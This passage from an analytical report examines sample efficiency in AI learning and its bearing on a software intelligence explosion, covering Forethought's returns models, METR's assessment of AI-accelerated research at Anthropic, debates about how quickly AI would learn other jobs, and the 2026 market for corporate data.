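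Using computation to replace real experience saves money only if the experience costs more than the computation. The Craftax agent trained for 48 hours on one GPU. At the prices used earlier for the walking robots, that would cost about $120, as much as paying someone to watch a real robot for four hours. A world model that took this much computation would therefore pay for itself if it saved more than four hours of robot practice. It would not pay for itself on Atari, because the games run quickly and cost almost nothing. The two-hour limit on Atari play is an artificial stand-in for tasks where experience is scarce.

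Byrnes objects that simulated practice still counts as practice. AlphaZero played about 40 million games against itself. Byrnes argues that if someone showed it needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could simulate the other 39,999,900, that would be interesting, but the total of 40 million would remain an important fact about how AlphaZero learns.

Methods that perform similarly with the same amount of real experience can use very different amounts of imagined experience. TD-MPC2 and EfficientZero V2 scored almost the same on the control tasks that provided joint positions, with the same number of real steps. But TD-MPC2 predicts 9,216 imagined states for each decision, while EfficientZero V2 predicts 32. Over 100,000 decisions, TD-MPC2 predicts about 920 million states and EfficientZero V2 about 3.2 million.

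## Sample efficiency and a software intelligence explosion

AI systems now do some of the work of AI research, including work on learning from fewer samples. Each improvement they find could make the next systems better researchers. This loop matters for takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly matching people to far exceeding them. Forecasters disagree about whether takeoff would last months or decades, and whether progress would be steady, accelerating or a single jump.

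*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, examines one kind of takeoff. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI software, and progress keeps accelerating even though the amount of hardware stays the same. Software here means everything except the hardware, including training methods and data. In reality, the amount of hardware would keep growing, but holding it fixed shows what software improvements could do alone.

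### When progress speeds up

Forethought explains the loop with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two AI researchers. The researchers find the easiest ideas first, so the next doubling takes more papers.

| | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers needed triple each time | 2 papers, 2 months | 6 papers, 3 months | 18 papers, 4.5 months |
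| Papers needed rise by half each time | 2 papers, 2 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months | 4.5 papers, 1.1 months |

In the first case progress slows down, which Forethought calls a fizzle. In the second, each doubling takes 75% as long as the last, so the times never total more than 8 months, however many doublings follow. Physical limits would end the process before it became infinite. A twofold rise in papers separates the two cases, because it exactly cancels the doubling of the workforce.

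Outside the toy model, the returns parameter r plays the same role. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If AI does all the research on fixed hardware, then

```
length of a doubling / length of the previous one = 2^(1/r − 1)
```

Progress accelerates if r is above 1. With r = 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, so if the first takes a month, the fifth takes about five days. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. If the first again takes a month, software would still improve about 30-fold in a little under a year, so progress can be very fast at first even when it is slowing down.

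A common way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Forethought cites central estimates by Epoch AI of 1.4 for image recognition (range 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess and 1.6 for the data efficiency of RL. The RL estimate is based directly on sample efficiency. Another analysis found that the data needed to reach a given level of performance on Atari games halved every 10 to 18 months.

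The figure of 1.6 doesn't show that better sample efficiency would cause an explosion. In the toy model, more efficient software lets the same hardware run more researchers. Halving the samples needed to train a model doesn't let the hardware run more copies of it afterwards, so better sample efficiency would have to speed up research in other ways.

### What fewer samples would change

Better sample efficiency could speed up a software intelligence explosion by shortening training runs. Forethought counts the length of training runs as one of two main obstacles to such an explosion. A model that needs half as many tokens could finish training in six weeks instead of three months. But this saves no time if the new method does twice as much computation on each token.

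The other obstacle is that fixed hardware can run only so many experiments at once. A researcher who learns more from each experiment needs fewer of them. This matters especially if developers train AI researchers with RL, because an attempt at a research task may involve training a network. In the earlier example from scientific computing, 64 attempts at one design task would cost about $154,000. A learner that needed a tenth as many attempts would reduce this to about $15,000.

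Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage of data won't stop the loop. Its first reason is that software progress already means reaching the same ability with less computation and less data, so an explosion doesn't depend on ever-larger datasets. Researchers can also use the same data in every experiment.

Forethought is less confident about the period before an explosion. Developers have a lot of code to train on but few records of good research taste, such as how a scientist decides which experiments to run. If skills learned through RL continue to transfer poorly, developers may have to build training tasks for most parts of AI research, which could delay automation significantly.

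### Techniques nobody has written about

Forethought counts a software intelligence explosion as starting at AI-human parity, when a company would make as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. At parity, the AI systems would be faster, more numerous and more knowledgeable than people, but would probably still need far more data to learn a new skill.

AI systems would make up for this with human writing about existing methods. A model learns about the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, from the original paper and millions of tutorials, discussions and programs. When AI systems invent a replacement, none of that material will exist for it. They could therefore fall behind human researchers on techniques the systems invented, even while matching them on techniques developed by humans. Forethought calls the resources needed to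 close this gap the paradigm tax.

The system that invents a technique could write a paper about it, but current models learn much less from a few papers than from a large body of examples. The system would therefore have to generate tutorials, programs and practice tasks that use the new technique in many settings. Generating them takes computation, and models often learn less well from generated text than from human text. A company could avoid these problems by staying with older techniques, but it would lose the benefits of the better new ones.

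Earlier experiments support both sides of this argument. The model that Thinking Machines trained on company documents still got most questions about them wrong, and doing research with a new technique is presumably harder than answering questions about it. But recent models have learned unfamiliar games in context with fewer actions than a typical person. If a technique is simple enough to learn from the prompt, the tax could be small. It would be largest for techniques that take a human researcher months of practice to master.

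### Data above human quality

Forethought's other concern is a human-quality ceiling, roughly the best training data that developers can easily obtain from human experts or from things people have made. Developers can raise the average quality of their data towards this ceiling by filtering out bad web pages or by paying specialists, as OpenAI reportedly did when it hired former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Neither method can raise quality much above the ceiling, because both depend on skills that people already have.

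To surpass the best human examples in their training data, AI systems have to construct better ones. One way is to think for a long time about each problem and then train on the result. AlphaGo Zero surpassed human players by training on the results of its own search. But Go has exact rules and a reliable score that takes almost no compute to calculate. An idea for training large models may look good in small experiments and fail in a large one, so checking it can take far more compute than checking a Go move.

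AI systems can also build harder practice tasks. Setting a difficult problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it, so human experts can already build tasks that train models beyond human performance. Forethought expects progress to slow once data passes human quality, but adds that data in many areas has been approaching that level for some time. If software progress in those areas has not slowed, the effect is probably small.

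### A constant tax and a growing one

Forethought concludes that data problems would slow a software intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating, because they make each transition between AI generations harder by about the same proportion. If every transition takes 50% longer, each is still shorter than the one before. Forethought would be surprised if these problems made an explosion take more than twice as long.

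The conclusion depends on how the tax changes from step to step. Suppose the first step in an intelligence explosion takes 12 months and each later step takes 0.7 times as long as the one before.

| Tax | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total for all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 8.4 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 40 months |
| 50% on the first two steps | 18 months | 12.6 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 50 months |
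| 50% on every step | 18 months | 12.6 | 8.8 | 6.2 | 60 months |
| Compounding by 1.2 | 14.4 months | 12.1 | 10.2 | 8.5 | 90 months |
| Compounding by 1.5 | 18 months | 18.9 | 19.8 | 20.8 | No limit |

If the slowdown grows by a factor of 1.5 per step, the first step takes 1.5 times as long, the second 2.25 times and the third about 3.4 times. Each step would otherwise take 0.7 times as long as the last, but now takes 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05 times as long, so progress stops accelerating. Acceleration ends once the factor reaches about 1.43, but even a factor of 1.2 more than doubles the total time. In this example, Forethought's guess of at most a twofold delay holds only if the factor is less than about 1.18.

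The argument for a constant tax is that each new paradigm arrives without a body of human writing about it, so each should be about equally hard to master. Nobody has measured whether this is true. The first techniques that AI systems invent may be similar enough to existing ones for human writing to remain useful, while later ones may be less similar. The tax would then grow, but only until human writing was no help at all. It could also grow if later techniques were harder to explain or practise.

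Better sample efficiency would have the opposite effect. A system that learned as efficiently as a person could master a new technique from a few papers and some experiments, and Forethought expects the paradigm tax to disappear at that point. It therefore describes the tax both as similar at every step and as something that eventually ends. The second description is closer to the 50-month row in the table, and it requires sample efficiency to improve early enough.

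A developer could test this by training a model on text that never mentions one important technique, then measuring how much generated material the model needs before it can do research with that technique. Repeating the test with several techniques, each building on the last, would show whether the amount needed stays constant.

### A brain-like learner on little hardware

In "Foom and Doom" (2025), Steven Byrnes argues that human-level general intelligence will come from a new, more brain-like learning method, not from today's language models. Once a version of that method does anything impressive, he expects that reaching superintelligence will take little further research. He therefore thinks the takeoff would be sharp even without a long series of AI systems improving their successors.

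Byrnes also guesses that such a system would need about one gaming GPU to think at human speed, and that this would be enough "even for training from scratch". If so, a data centre with 100,000 comparable chips could run 100,000 copies soon after the first one worked. The paradigm tax would hardly apply, because these learners would not need a large body of writing about each new technique.

A rough calculation shows how large a change this would be. A gaming GPU that performs 100 trillion operations per second would perform about 3 × 10²¹ in a year. It would take about 30,000 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the scale of recent leading models.

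The usual reply is that greater sample efficiency requires more computation. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with 20 times as many weights as a compute-optimal one can match its performance with about a quarter of the data, but training it takes five times as much computation. The five averaged Atari networks also used far more GPU time than a single one. A system that learned language from as few words as a child hears might need more computation than today's models because of all its replaying, simulating and planning. Its takeoff would then depend on large data centres, which are easier for governments to monitor than gaming computers.

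Sample efficiency can improve without extra computation. Training first on generated grid patterns let a language model learn from less text and with less computation. Most of the larger data savings in earlier sections did require more computation, but they came from variations on existing methods. Byrnes is predicting a method that nobody has built, so the same trade may not apply to it.

He starts from an estimate of how much computation the brain performs, and he says that sample efficiency is not his main reason for expecting low hardware needs. The disagreement therefore depends mostly on that estimate, and on whether a computer could learn the way the brain does with as little computation. Evidence about how much computation it takes to make current networks more sample-efficient is only indirectly relevant.

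### Whether inefficient learners can do the research

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel raises a problem for takeoffs that start from language models. He says the leading companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. Systems without human-level sample efficiency would therefore have to make the discoveries needed to reach it. Patel leaves open whether they can.

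Inefficient learning matters less for common office tasks, because a company can train a model on a task once and use it billions of times. Research offers less opportunity to reuse training in this way, because new results are not in the training data and a researcher may get only a few large experiments from which to learn why an idea failed. But much of research is writing code, running tests and looking for errors, which models can practise on a large scale. AI systems could speed up that work for years before they could replace the people who choose the research direction.

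The best public evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its employees. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the report, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the speedup were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

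METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, which is evidence that inefficient learners can speed up AI research considerably. But METR found that AI systems could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on their own, although researchers reported "signs of life". Patel's question is about contributions of this kind, so METR's assessment does not settle it.

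The doubling of overall progress probably required a much larger increase in research labour. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, estimates the increase in Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*:

1. Capability depends on training computation as well as on algorithms. If training computation keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
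2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computation for experiments. If they matter equally and only labour increases, it has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so the increase needed after several months is larger, perhaps 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models make them about 12 times as productive, which is close to this estimate. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation assumes no serious bottleneck. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found none that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year.

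There are several reasons for caution. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the central conclusion. The estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. The benchmarks behind the estimate consist of tasks with clear answers, which are the easiest to improve on through RL.

### What the acceleration says about r

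Progress can speed up without r being high. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who also writes for Forethought, treats the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research but only moderate evidence that an explosion will follow. An explosion depends on a loop with three links: better models have to supply more research labour, that labour has to increase total research effort even if computation doesn't grow, and that effort has to produce better models. Davidson thinks the assessment greatly strengthens the case for the first link. On the second, he argues that a doubling of progress without an obvious shortage of computation rules out the strongest bottleneck theories, but that a shortage could still appear later.

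The evidence on the second link may be weaker than Davidson suggests, because Anthropic's computation for experiments was probably not constant. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computation. METR's confidence that training computation did not cause the acceleration leaves this possibility open, since research also uses computation for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt:

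```
software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computation^0.45
```

Progress becomes 2.5 times as fast if labour and research computation both increase by a factor of 2.5, but only about 1.7 times as fast if labour alone does. After accounting for growth in research computation, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. In a software intelligence explosion, only labour would keep growing.

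A new training method can also speed up progress without any feedback loop. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, at about the time developers turned to reasoning models and RL. The shift to RL coincided with this large acceleration even though RL needs many samples. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so the doubling at Anthropic is in addition to most of that earlier change.

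### Better algorithms or better data

Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed this in December, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. The disclosure supports the idea that software can improve quickly without a matching rise in training computation.

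McCandlish's figure does not show how many samples the models needed, because the same amount of computation can train models on very different numbers of samples. Training takes about six operations per active weight for each token, so a budget of 10²⁶ operations could train a model with 1 trillion active weights on 17 trillion tokens, or one with 100 billion on 170 trillion.

OpenAI's pretraining results have the same limitation. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, reports how well OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 predicted held-out text. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The test text came from OpenAI's own code, so better training data for programming could account for some of the improvement,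 along with better algorithms and more computation. The trend shows that pretraining has not stalled for lack of good data. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his company's curve, which also falls. He points out that this measure does not depend on RL, so neither curve shows how much RL contributes.

In the experiment mentioned earlier, Patel and Han (*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, 2026) measured the effects of newer data and newer training recipes separately. They used small models, public datasets from 2019 to 2025 and ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. That is about 3.6 doublings of efficiency from data and 1.9 from recipes, so roughly two-thirds of the doublings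 came from data.

This matters for Forethought's argument because a constant tax raises the research input needed for each doubling by the same proportion and leaves r unchanged, whereas r falls if returns to better data diminish faster above the human-quality ceiling. If r is 1.4, with about two-thirds of it (0.92) coming from data and 0.48 from recipes, then halving the returns to data above the ceiling lowers r to about 0.94, and progress slows instead of accelerating. With these figures, data would have to keep more than 56% of its former returns for acceleration to continue.

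The figures come from different sources, so this is an illustration and not a forecast. The estimate of 1.4 is for image recognition, and Patel and Han's largest training runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶. Some recipe improvements help large models much more than small ones, so the split at the frontier could be quite different.

That dependence on scale creates a further problem for estimates of r. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains the problem with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the new ones appear 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company trains the new algorithms with only 10²⁵ operations, the old ones could match the result with 2.5 × 10²⁵,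 so the new ones are only 2.5 times as efficient at that scale.

The smaller figure applies to an explosion on fixed hardware. Using it lowers the growth rate of efficiency, and therefore r, by about a quarter, so an r of 1.4 would fall to about 1.07 and an r of 1.2 to about 0.9. Forethought warned in its September essay that the effect might halve r and could plausibly prevent an explosion. Davidson now thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, and training runs do not grow much in that time. He asks companies to publish these measurements, which would show how much of their progress would continue on fixed hardware.

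## How quickly AI would learn other work

After a software intelligence explosion, AI systems would be far better at AI research, but not necessarily at accounting, nursing or selling aircraft parts, because their training would have focused on research and related skills such as programming and mathematics. Forethought expects them to catch up quickly, and guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the explosion. Tom Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity*, published in May 2026, argues that AI will become skilled in most other fields only through slow and expensive use in the real economy.

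### Learning methods and trained networks

Forethought's case depends on the difference between a trained network and the method that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's training method can produce a strong player of either game. The Transformer was designed to process language and now also works for images, sound and robot control. The human brain evolved on the savannah but can learn string theory. Forethought infers that a learning method developed on digital tasks would also work for most jobs, provided it doesn't look highly specialised.

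AlphaZero and the Transformer show that a method can work in many fields, but not that it can learn from few samples in all of them. AlphaZero started from random weights for each of Go, chess and shogi and needed millions of practice games to learn each one, so learning one game did not reduce the number of samples needed for the next. These games also have exact rules and a fully visible board. For StarCraft II, where players see only part of the map, DeepMind used a different method and a large collection of human games. Developers who applied the Transformer to images or robots still had to collect images or robot data.

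Sample efficiency may be harder to transfer, because a learner often needs fewer samples when it has built-in assumptions about its task. EMPA learned simple video games about as fast as people because it started with concepts such as objects and contact, which would help little in preparing a tax return. A method selected for learning programming from few samples might likewise rely on every attempt being graded quickly and reliably.

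People are a better precedent, because the same brain learns from little data in almost every field. The comparison somewhat overstates how general human learning is, though, since people designed the jobs, and a job that nobody could learn wouldn't exist. Forethought adds that evolution never selected for transfer to modern work, whereas a company can. It could develop a method on some digital tasks, test it on very different ones, such as World of Warcraft or specialised accounting software, and keep whatever transfers. These tests would expose a method that worked only on code, but not one that relied on something true of all digital tasks, such as easy retries, so the few real-world tests that Forethought also proposes would matter a great deal.

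Sceptics use driving as a counterexample. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, cites a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They found that self-driving cars followed a path similar to AlphaZero's but took decades instead of hours, because safety and practical problems limit the speed of each round of learning. This shows that a method that needs many samples takes a long time to learn a task where practice is slow. It is weaker evidence about a learner that needs only 20 hours of practice, as a teenager does.

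### Three hundred years of work in four months

Forethought sees several ways to reach human-level sample efficiency, including better training methods, training data that AI generates from a few real examples, and entirely new approaches. It also expects in-context learning to improve greatly, probably once models can store notes in their internal representations instead of in words. It is unsure whether training from scratch will ever be as sample-efficient as human learning.

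Even an efficient learner needs some data about each job. Forethought suggests that 1,000 people in each occupation could record their screens and wear head cameras for four months. That would produce about 333 years of working experience for each occupation, or about eight 40-year careers. New employees usually become competent in far less time, so this should be more than enough for a learner as efficient as a person.

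The total of 333 years overstates how varied the experience would be. All 1,000 people would record the same four months, so an accountant's recordings might miss the end of the financial year, and nobody's would show how a decision turned out two years later. The recordings might also miss rare events. An emergency that a worker meets on average once in 1,000 years of work would have only about a 28% chance of appearing in them. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, warn that when a small dataset is enough for good test results, developers may deploy systems that have seen too few unusual cases.

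Reed doubts that the recordings would be useful so soon. In the Transformer article, he imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera, describing their work aloud and answering the AI's questions. He expects the project would need months of data to begin, the first attempt would fail, and researchers would need more time to learn how to use such data. These delays could lengthen a takeoff by several years. The article adds that recordings of experts at work are probably too unstructured for current training methods. Forethought's plan uses a future method that could learn from messy data as people do, but it might still take several attempts.

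### Data that does not exist yet

Reed argues that AI systems become good only at what they can practise. If so, even a sample-efficient learner would be held back in most jobs, because there are no records of the work to learn from. To show how unusual programming is, Reed asks how well models would write code if the Internet had never existed, and guesses that reaching today's level would take tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks most other work is in the position programming would be in without the Internet. He compares training a model on text about such work to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

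One of his examples is the card game Dominion. Claude could write plausible strategy advice for it but could not play it well. More recent models did better in Ou's board-game test. They improved by playing, which fits Reed's view that practice is necessary, but they needed only ten games.

The shortage of existing records is also less of a problem for Forethought because it proposes to make new ones. Reed's stronger objection is that some information doesn't exist until people act. He argues, following the economist Friedrich Hayek, that whether a product is good depends on what millions of buyers choose, and nobody can record or simulate those choices in advance.

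This objection applies more to new strategies than to existing jobs. A camera on a salesperson records how customers react to today's products and arguments, which is enough to learn much of the present job, but not how they would react to a product an AI system has just invented. Forethought's one-year forecast is about work people already do, while Reed mainly disputes the idea that superintelligence in every field could emerge from a data centre. AI could therefore take over most routine selling within a year and still need years of trial and error to sell far better than anyone has.

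Running many copies of a learner can't remove the need for successive trials. Suppose a sales strategy takes six months to show results and the learner has to revise it five times. The six trials would take three years. A thousand copies could test a thousand strategies in each round, but they couldn't start the second round before the first had finished. A learner that needed only one revision would finish in a year. Both sides accept that some delays of this kind will remain. The Transformer article gives the example of medicines that slow ageing, which might take 60 years to prove effective.

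Reed also argues that researchers need real problems to judge a learning method. If they have only test scores, they will choose the method that scores best, even if it does so by exploiting flaws in the tests. His title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. AI research and programming are partial exceptions, because AI companies do both and can see whether their models have become more useful. Reed adds that jobs may change as AI takes over parts of them, which would make old recordings less relevant.

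### Where the two forecasts part

Forethought and Reed agree that today's trained networks transfer poorly between fields and that AI will need data from real work. They still disagree on three points, and future observations could favour one side on each.

| Disagreement | Would favour Forethought | Would favour Reed |
|---|---|---|
| Whether digital tests can identify a good learning method | The method that learns unfamiliar software tasks from the fewest samples also learns real jobs from the fewest | Rankings on digital tasks don't predict rankings at work |
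| Whether recordings can replace practice | A model trained only on recordings does the job about as well as the people recorded | The model becomes competent only after doing the job for a long time |
| How soon the data will be available | Leading firms in competitive industries license their data | Only failed or failing firms sell |

A developer could test the first disagreement now by ranking several training methods by how many samples each needs to learn programming tasks, then ranking them again on a job such as bookkeeping. Poor transfer by a single trained model would not settle the disagreement. Experience Distillation, for example, brought little improvement on tasks the model had not practised, but it might have worked well if the model had practised them.

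### Why firms sell or withhold their data

A company that gives its internal data to an AI developer may help its competitors, because the developer can sell them the resulting system. Forethought acknowledges that companies normally refuse to share such data, and that AI developers win business customers by promising never to train on their data. It expects this to change as AI becomes more capable, because the data would then be worth more to the whole economy than the company could earn from it alone. The developer could pay the company more than its expected future profits, perhaps in shares of the developer.

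A footnote in the newsletter version of Forethought's essay shows how such a sale could still fail. Three companies that make bread, butter and cheese each earn $1 a year from sandwiches. If all three sell their data, the industry's profits rise to $9, or $3 each. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third company controls the missing ingredient and takes $4. That leaves the two sellers with $1 between them, down from $2, so no pair wants to sell without the third. Even a deal among all three is unstable, because any company that gets $3 could get $4 by holding out. Forethought isn't sure how realistic this is.

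It presents exclusive arrangements as more promising, in which a developer trains a system on one firm's data and only that firm can use it. A reader commenting on an essay by willdepue similarly proposes that models learn on the job inside the customer's own systems and send nothing back to the developer. Another reader, who talks to companies trying to adopt Claude, reports that these companies can hardly describe their own workflows. A model that learned by doing the work would not need a complete description, but it would have to retain what it learned, which in-context learning alone doesn't achieve.

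If 100 firms each recorded ten people and kept the data private, the 333 years of experience would be split up, and each firm's system would learn from about three years of work. That is too little for most current training methods but might be plenty for a learner as efficient as a person. With better sample efficiency, firms' refusal to pool data would therefore matter less. Many firms would also have a weaker bargaining position, since a developer could train a system to do the same job using a competitor's data. Reed expects holders of data to become much more powerful and points to Ukraine, which already uses its data as leverage. That prediction is more plausible for data nobody else has, such as wartime records of drone use, than for data on ordinary office work.

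Firms began to sell internal records in large numbers in 2026, but many of the sellers had no business left to protect. Bomey's *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (2026) reports that Google won the bankruptcy auction for the defunct airline's data. The collection includes about 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), so Google paid less than two cents per message. The same summary describes a founder who closed his startup, received about $25,000 for its code, and expected perhaps $15,000 for its documents and chats. His broker had handled more than 150 such deals.

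Companies still in business are also receiving offers. Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026) gives a range of $350,000 to $1.8 million for a company's files. The Chinese news service 财联社's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026) reports that the founder of Warmly, a startup that another company was buying, turned down an offer of up to $300,000. It also reports that Protege, which helps firms sell data, has handled at least $100 million of deals so far in 2026, up from about $30 million in the same period of 2025.

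These records contain some of what Reed considers missing. In 财联社's example, a support ticket describes a login failure, engineers discuss the cause in chat, an email gives the solution and a code repository stores the change. Together, these records show the steps of the work as well as its result. However, MIT Technology Review found that no company had published tests comparing such data with the alternatives, so the prices reflect buyers' hopes rather than how much a model learns from the data.

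Meta tried a recording plan similar to Forethought's on its own staff. In April 2026 it began recording American employees' keystrokes, mouse movements and screens to teach models how people use computers. Employees could not opt out at first. More than 1,800 signed a petition against the programme, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). They feared that it would capture passwords and immigration documents or help replace workers. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) reports that the programme started on 21 April and that Meta suspended it on 22 June, after finding that other staff could see some of the data.

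Recording therefore lasted about two months, half of what Forethought's plan requires. The programme was still suspended in September, and Meta has not said whether it trained a model on the recordings. Meta owned the computers, employed the workers and built the models, so it didn't need to persuade another firm. The programme's failure suggests that employees and data security could delay the plan even where competition between firms doesn't. Better security and voluntary participation might avoid both problems, and Meta says participation would be optional if the programme returned.

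### Who would gain

In 2020, Tucker and colleagues examined what would happen if AI systems needed less data. They distinguished an access effect, in which more people can reach a given level of performance, from a performance effect, in which everyone gets better results from the data they already have. The performance effect can help large firms more than small ones, though many people expect the access effect to help small firms catch up.

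Suppose a system's error rate is 1 divided by the square root of its number of examples, and a new method makes each example as useful as four were before. The leader has 10,000 examples and the follower has 100. The last two columns show the average number of tasks a system completes before its first error, using the paper's formula p/(1 − p), where p is the system's success rate.

| | Error rate before | Error rate after | Tasks before an error, old method | Tasks before an error, new method |
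|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | 10% | 5% | 9 | 19 |
| Leader | 1% | 0.5% | 99 | 199 |

The difference in error rates falls from 9 percentage points to 4.5, but the difference in tasks completed rises from 90 to 180. Which number matters depends on the work. A film recommender is still useful if it makes occasional mistakes, while a system that makes payments may be valuable only if it rarely fails. Large firms also tend to have more products and customers, so the same improvement earns them more.

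The access effect is easy to see in 2025 and 2026, when open models were only months behind the best closed ones. Followers gained much of this access by training on larger models' outputs instead of learning from small datasets of their own. According to the Transformer article, this can in effect multiply a smaller company's computation several times, and Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did it illicitly. The leaders still stayed ahead, which fits the prediction that better data efficiency need not change how competitors rank.

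The 2020 analysis leaves out two things that would matter in a takeoff. It doesn't consider how much computation learning takes. Many of the methods described earlier save samples by using more computation, which favours companies with large data centres. It also predicts an unchanged order only by assuming that everyone has the same algorithms. A company that developed a far more sample-efficient learner and kept it secret could enter one industry after another. Reed also expects AI companies to enter other industries, but to get data they could obtain only by running businesses themselves.

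Tucker and colleagues are unsure whether data would become more or less valuable. They state that if a new method multiplies the value of each example, one more example becomes worth more, but this isn't true in general. In the calculation above, an additional example reduces the error rate only half as much as before, because the system already performs better. Rising data sales in 2026 are therefore poor evidence that training has become more data-efficient. A simpler explanation is that developers want agents to do office work and had few records of it.

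Two related predictions fit events better, whatever the cause. Tucker and colleagues expected that if data became more valuable, doctors and lawyers might earn good money by labelling it. Token Runner cites a report that people who train AI, including doctors and lawyers, typically earn between $20 and $200 an hour. In September 2025, xAI dismissed at least 500 mostly generalist tutors while promising to hire more specialists. Tucker and colleagues also expected that valuable data could increase surveillance but make it worth paying to protect privacy. Meta's programme fits the prediction about surveillance, and the Spirit sale fits the one about privacy. *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Google agreed to exclude health, disciplinary and other sensitive records, remove identifying details and let an independent assessor check the result,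 and that the flight attendants' union then withdrew its objection.

Predictions about misuse are harder to check, because models' abilities, open releases and defences all changed at once. Tucker and colleagues give the example of deepfakes, which became more dangerous when a system could imitate a person from as few as 32 video frames instead of thousands of hours. They expected better data efficiency to help both attackers and defenders, and the outcome to depend on which side improved faster. Someone who downloads an open model today needs no training data to misuse it, so a shortage of data protects people less than it did in 2020.

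People who defend AI models against attacks still face a shortage of experts. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice environments that train models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. He told the publication Transformer that this work depends on specialists in attacking AI systems, and that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire". A model that needed fewer examples from these specialists would be easier to defend, although an attacker using the same learning method could also adapt faster.
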